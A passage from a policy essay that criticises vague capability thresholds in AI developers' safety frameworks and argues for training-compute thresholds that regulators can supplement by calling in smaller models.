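Critics also find the thresholds vague. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes OpenAI's High threshold for hacking as unclear and says that AI might greatly strengthen human hackers before it could automate their work. Words such as "significantly" and "severe" in the weapons thresholds leave room for interpretation, as "periphery" did in the ABM treaty. Some vagueness is useful, as it was in Canfil's satellite experiment, because a developer could train a model to come out just below a precise threshold. But a vague standard needs someone other than the designer to interpret it, and for most of these thresholds the company's own leaders make the final interpretation.

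A simple numerical threshold, such as one for training compute, avoids much of this. Developers know how much training compute they will use before they build a model, while the Astra tests found a dangerous capability in a model that OpenAI had already built. Anthropic wants outside bodies to decide which developers must submit risk analyses, without burdening smaller ones. Those bodies could use training compute to choose, provided that regulators could also call in a model below the threshold when tests or incidents pointed to a dangerous capability, as the European Commission already can.
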